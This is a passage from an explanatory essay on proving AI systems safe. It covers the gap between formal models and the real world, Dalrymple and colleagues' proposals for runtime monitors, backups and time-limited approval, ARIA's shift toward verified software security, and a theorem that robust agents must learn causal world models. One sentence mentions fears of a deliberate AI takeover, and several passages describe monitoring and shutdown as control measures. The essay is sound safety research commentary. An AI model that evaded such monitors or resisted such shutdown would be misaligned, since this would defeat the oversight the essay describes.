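A proof of this kind shows that a system is safe if the world behaves as the model describes, but it cannot show that the world does behave that way. Critics therefore doubt that such proofs will provide strong guarantees against the most serious threats from AI. They cite examples such as the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal tools to check part of its landing computer's design for errors, but such checks could not rule out a torn parachute.

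This objection is strongest when harm depends on living things. Dalrymple and colleagues propose an AI system that would approve a DNA sequence for synthesis only after verifying that the risk of harmful use is below a set limit. That requires a model of how molecular structures cause disease. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that modelling biological harm would take roughly a thousand years' worth of progress in microbiology. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough, because whether a molecule is toxic also depends on facts about human cells.

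They reply that a model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most e at each step. A system that is proven safe in the model for n steps is then safe in the real world with probability at least

> (1 − e)ⁿ

If the chance of a model error at each step, e, is one in 10,000, the chance of no error over 1,000 steps is about 90%. To keep the added risk over those steps below 10⁻⁴, e would have to be about 10⁻⁷. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating this would take about 30 million observed steps without a model error, and the result would hold only for conditions like those observed.

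Human behaviour is especially hard to predict, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling each person with a set of possible behaviours and proving safety for all of them. This makes the model more likely to include what actually happens, but the system has to be more cautious. For example, if the model assumes that any pedestrian might step into the road at any moment, a car can pass a crowded pavement only very slowly.

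They also argue that the most worrying AI systems are those that can reliably carry out complicated plans, and that if such systems can exist, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible too. This argument addresses fears of a deliberate takeover better than fears of accidents, since a system can cause harm that it did not foresee. It also does not follow that people could read and check the model such a system uses.

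Proponents' broadest reply is that every safety method relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model makes those beliefs explicit. This is an advantage over a test score, because a regulator can challenge a written assumption. But the reply also implies that the guarantee holds only if those beliefs are accurate.

Some assumptions can be checked while the system is running. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend a monitor that looks for signs that the model is wrong and hands control to a backup. For a self-driving car, the backup must be able to bring the car to a safe state, and its safety proof should rest on weaker assumptions about the surroundings. They also suggest approving a system for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or shut down. These measures would not protect the first patients who take the hospital's altered tablets, because nothing would look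 wrong until someone reacted badly.

### Software, where the model can be exact

The gap between model and world is much smaller for software. Engineers can derive a program's behaviour from its text if they have a precise definition of what each instruction does, and a proof can then cover every permitted input without using probabilities. DARPA, the US defence research agency, tested formally verified software on real vehicles, including a manned helicopter, in its HACMS programme. According to ARIA's second thesis, verified components such as the seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by testers.

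The main obstacle has been the labor required, since verifying seL4 took 20 person-years. According to the thesis, proof effort has scaled poorly with system size, but AI tools could change this.

Even a proof that is easy to produce covers only the properties that someone has specified. For example, a proof might show that a program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. That proof does not cover larger inputs, and a program without memory errors can still give wrong answers.

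Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. Users also need evidence that the program they are running is the one the proof covers, which is especially hard to get when the program runs on someone else's computer.

ARIA has now made software security the initial focus of its programme. In November 2025, it cancelled a competition to choose a team to develop specialised AI for the gatekeeper and moved the £18 million set aside for this work to general tools for modelling and proof. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that frontier models had improved faster than he expected, so many of the necessary abilities would probably arrive without the programme's help. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections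 of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, gives another reason in the second thesis, published in May 2026. Timely international agreement on using a gatekeeper for powerful AI had become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. It still intends to move on to energy, transport and medical devices, and its example specifications still include a limit on harm compared with doing nothing. Ammann suggests that it may be necessary to verify the consistency of scientific models, such as those of climate or epidemics, instead of their correctness.

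The change means starting where models are most nearly exact, although ARIA does not present it as a response to the objection about model coverage. Ammann also expects that as AI produces more of the proofs, trust will depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions. The programme is therefore also developing tools to help people find hidden assumptions and counterexamples.

### Can a robust system do without a world model?

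World models are hard to build and check, so developers might prefer to train a system that performs well under every shift. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that, under certain conditions, such a system must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. A causal model describes which variables influence which others, and so predicts what happens when somebody changes one of them.

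Their theorem has these conditions:

- The agent's decision affects its reward but does not change the other variables that determine the reward.
- No single policy is best under every shift.
- The shifts include changes to individual variables and random mixtures of such changes.
- The agent knows which shift it faces, and its average reward is close to the best possible under each one.

For almost all environments that meet these conditions, the agent's decisions under the different shifts are enough to reconstruct the causal model of everything that affects its reward. The reconstruction is exact if the agent is always optimal. If the agent falls slightly short of optimal, the errors in the reconstructed probabilities are roughly proportional to the shortfall.

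A medical example shows how decisions can reveal a probability. Suppose treatment is worthwhile whenever a patient's chance of having a disease is above 20%. We tell the agent that somebody has infected a randomly chosen share q of the population, and we gradually increase q. If b is the natural rate of the disease, the new rate is

> q + (1 − q) × b

If an optimal agent starts recommending treatment at q = 10%, the new rate at that point must be 20%, so b is about 11%. The proof uses many such switching points to recover the rest of the model.

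The theorem implies that training for robustness does not remove the need for causal knowledge. If two causal models fit the training data equally well but require different decisions after a shift, the data alone cannot ensure that the agent performs well after the shift. However, the theorem does not provide a model that people can audit. The knowledge may be spread throughout a neural network, and reconstructing it from behaviour would require observing the agent's decisions under a very large number of shifts.

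The theorem also concerns average reward, so a nearly optimal agent can still be wrong about a rare disaster. If the reconstructed probabilities are accurate only to within one percentage point, they cannot show whether a risk is below 10⁻⁴. The theorem does not apply to a system that avoids harm by giving up reward. For example, a delivery robot that never leaves its depot can avoid running people over without a model of any city, although it performs badly in every city.
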